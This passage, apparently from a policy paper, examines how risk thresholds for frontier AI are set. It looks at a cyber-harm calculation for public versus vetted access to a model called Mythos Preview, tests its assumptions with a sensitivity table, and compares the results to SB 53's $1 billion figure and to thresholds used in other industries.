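One objection is that a formal method merely moves the anchor to an earlier step, and Anterola and colleagues' cyber calculation supports it. They chose the inputs for their ten types of attack so that the harm without AI would add up to $500 billion, Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of yearly cybercrime damage. They then compared the result with the $1 billion figure in SB 53, which legislators never explained. The comparison also mixes units, because SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the $1 billion as a rough reference.

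The $500 billion total is partly a judgment. About $200 billion of it is the cost to businesses, which Lukosiute and colleagues estimated from a British survey. The survey asked firms only about their most disruptive incident, so they assumed that a firm's total yearly cost was three times the cost of that incident. They reasoned that the multiplier could be anywhere from 1 to about 20, which would put the cost to businesses between roughly $60 billion and $1.2 trillion. They think the lower end is more plausible, and their 90% range for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also call such totals "insufficient" for setting risk thresholds.

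The best reply is that readers can see and change these assumptions. The table shows how the result changes when one input at a time is halved or doubled.

| Input changed | Result | Halved | As published | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime without AI, $500 billion | Harm added by public access | $34 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI, $500 billion | Harm added by vetted access | $0.16 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
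| Acceptable harm, $1 billion | Exposure allowed, compared with public access | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Normal AI progress, 16.4 points a year | Speedup with Mythos Preview | 5.3 times | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |

The uncertainty about total cybercrime has little effect on the decision, because public access adds far more than $1 billion in every column and vetted access adds less than $1 billion. The baseline for AI progress matters more, because halving it would put Mythos Preview over the threshold of five. A committee with limited time should therefore study the normal rate of progress before improving the estimate of cybercrime.

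Readers can also find mistakes in a published calculation. To estimate individuals' losses, Lukosiute and colleagues divided the losses in an American survey by the share of cybercrime that the survey covered. Their table lists this share as 14%, but the formula in the same table uses 30%. The worldwide loss is about $440 billion with 14% and about $210 billion with 30%. Readers can't check SB 53's threshold of 50 people in this way, because the legislature published no calculation for it.

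However, halving and doubling a threshold is useful only if the real disagreement is about that large. Lukosiute and colleagues describe $100 billion, a hundred times the figure in SB 53, as a commonly cited threshold for catastrophic damage. If Anterola and colleagues had used it as their benchmark, public access to Mythos Preview, at $67.9 billion, would have been acceptable. The formula can't determine which benchmark is right, because that depends on how much harm people will tolerate.

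Other industries don't agree on a threshold that AI regulators could borrow. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* reports that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, yet the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people still ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. An AI regulator who copied one of these limits would have a precedent, but would still need to explain why it was right for AI.
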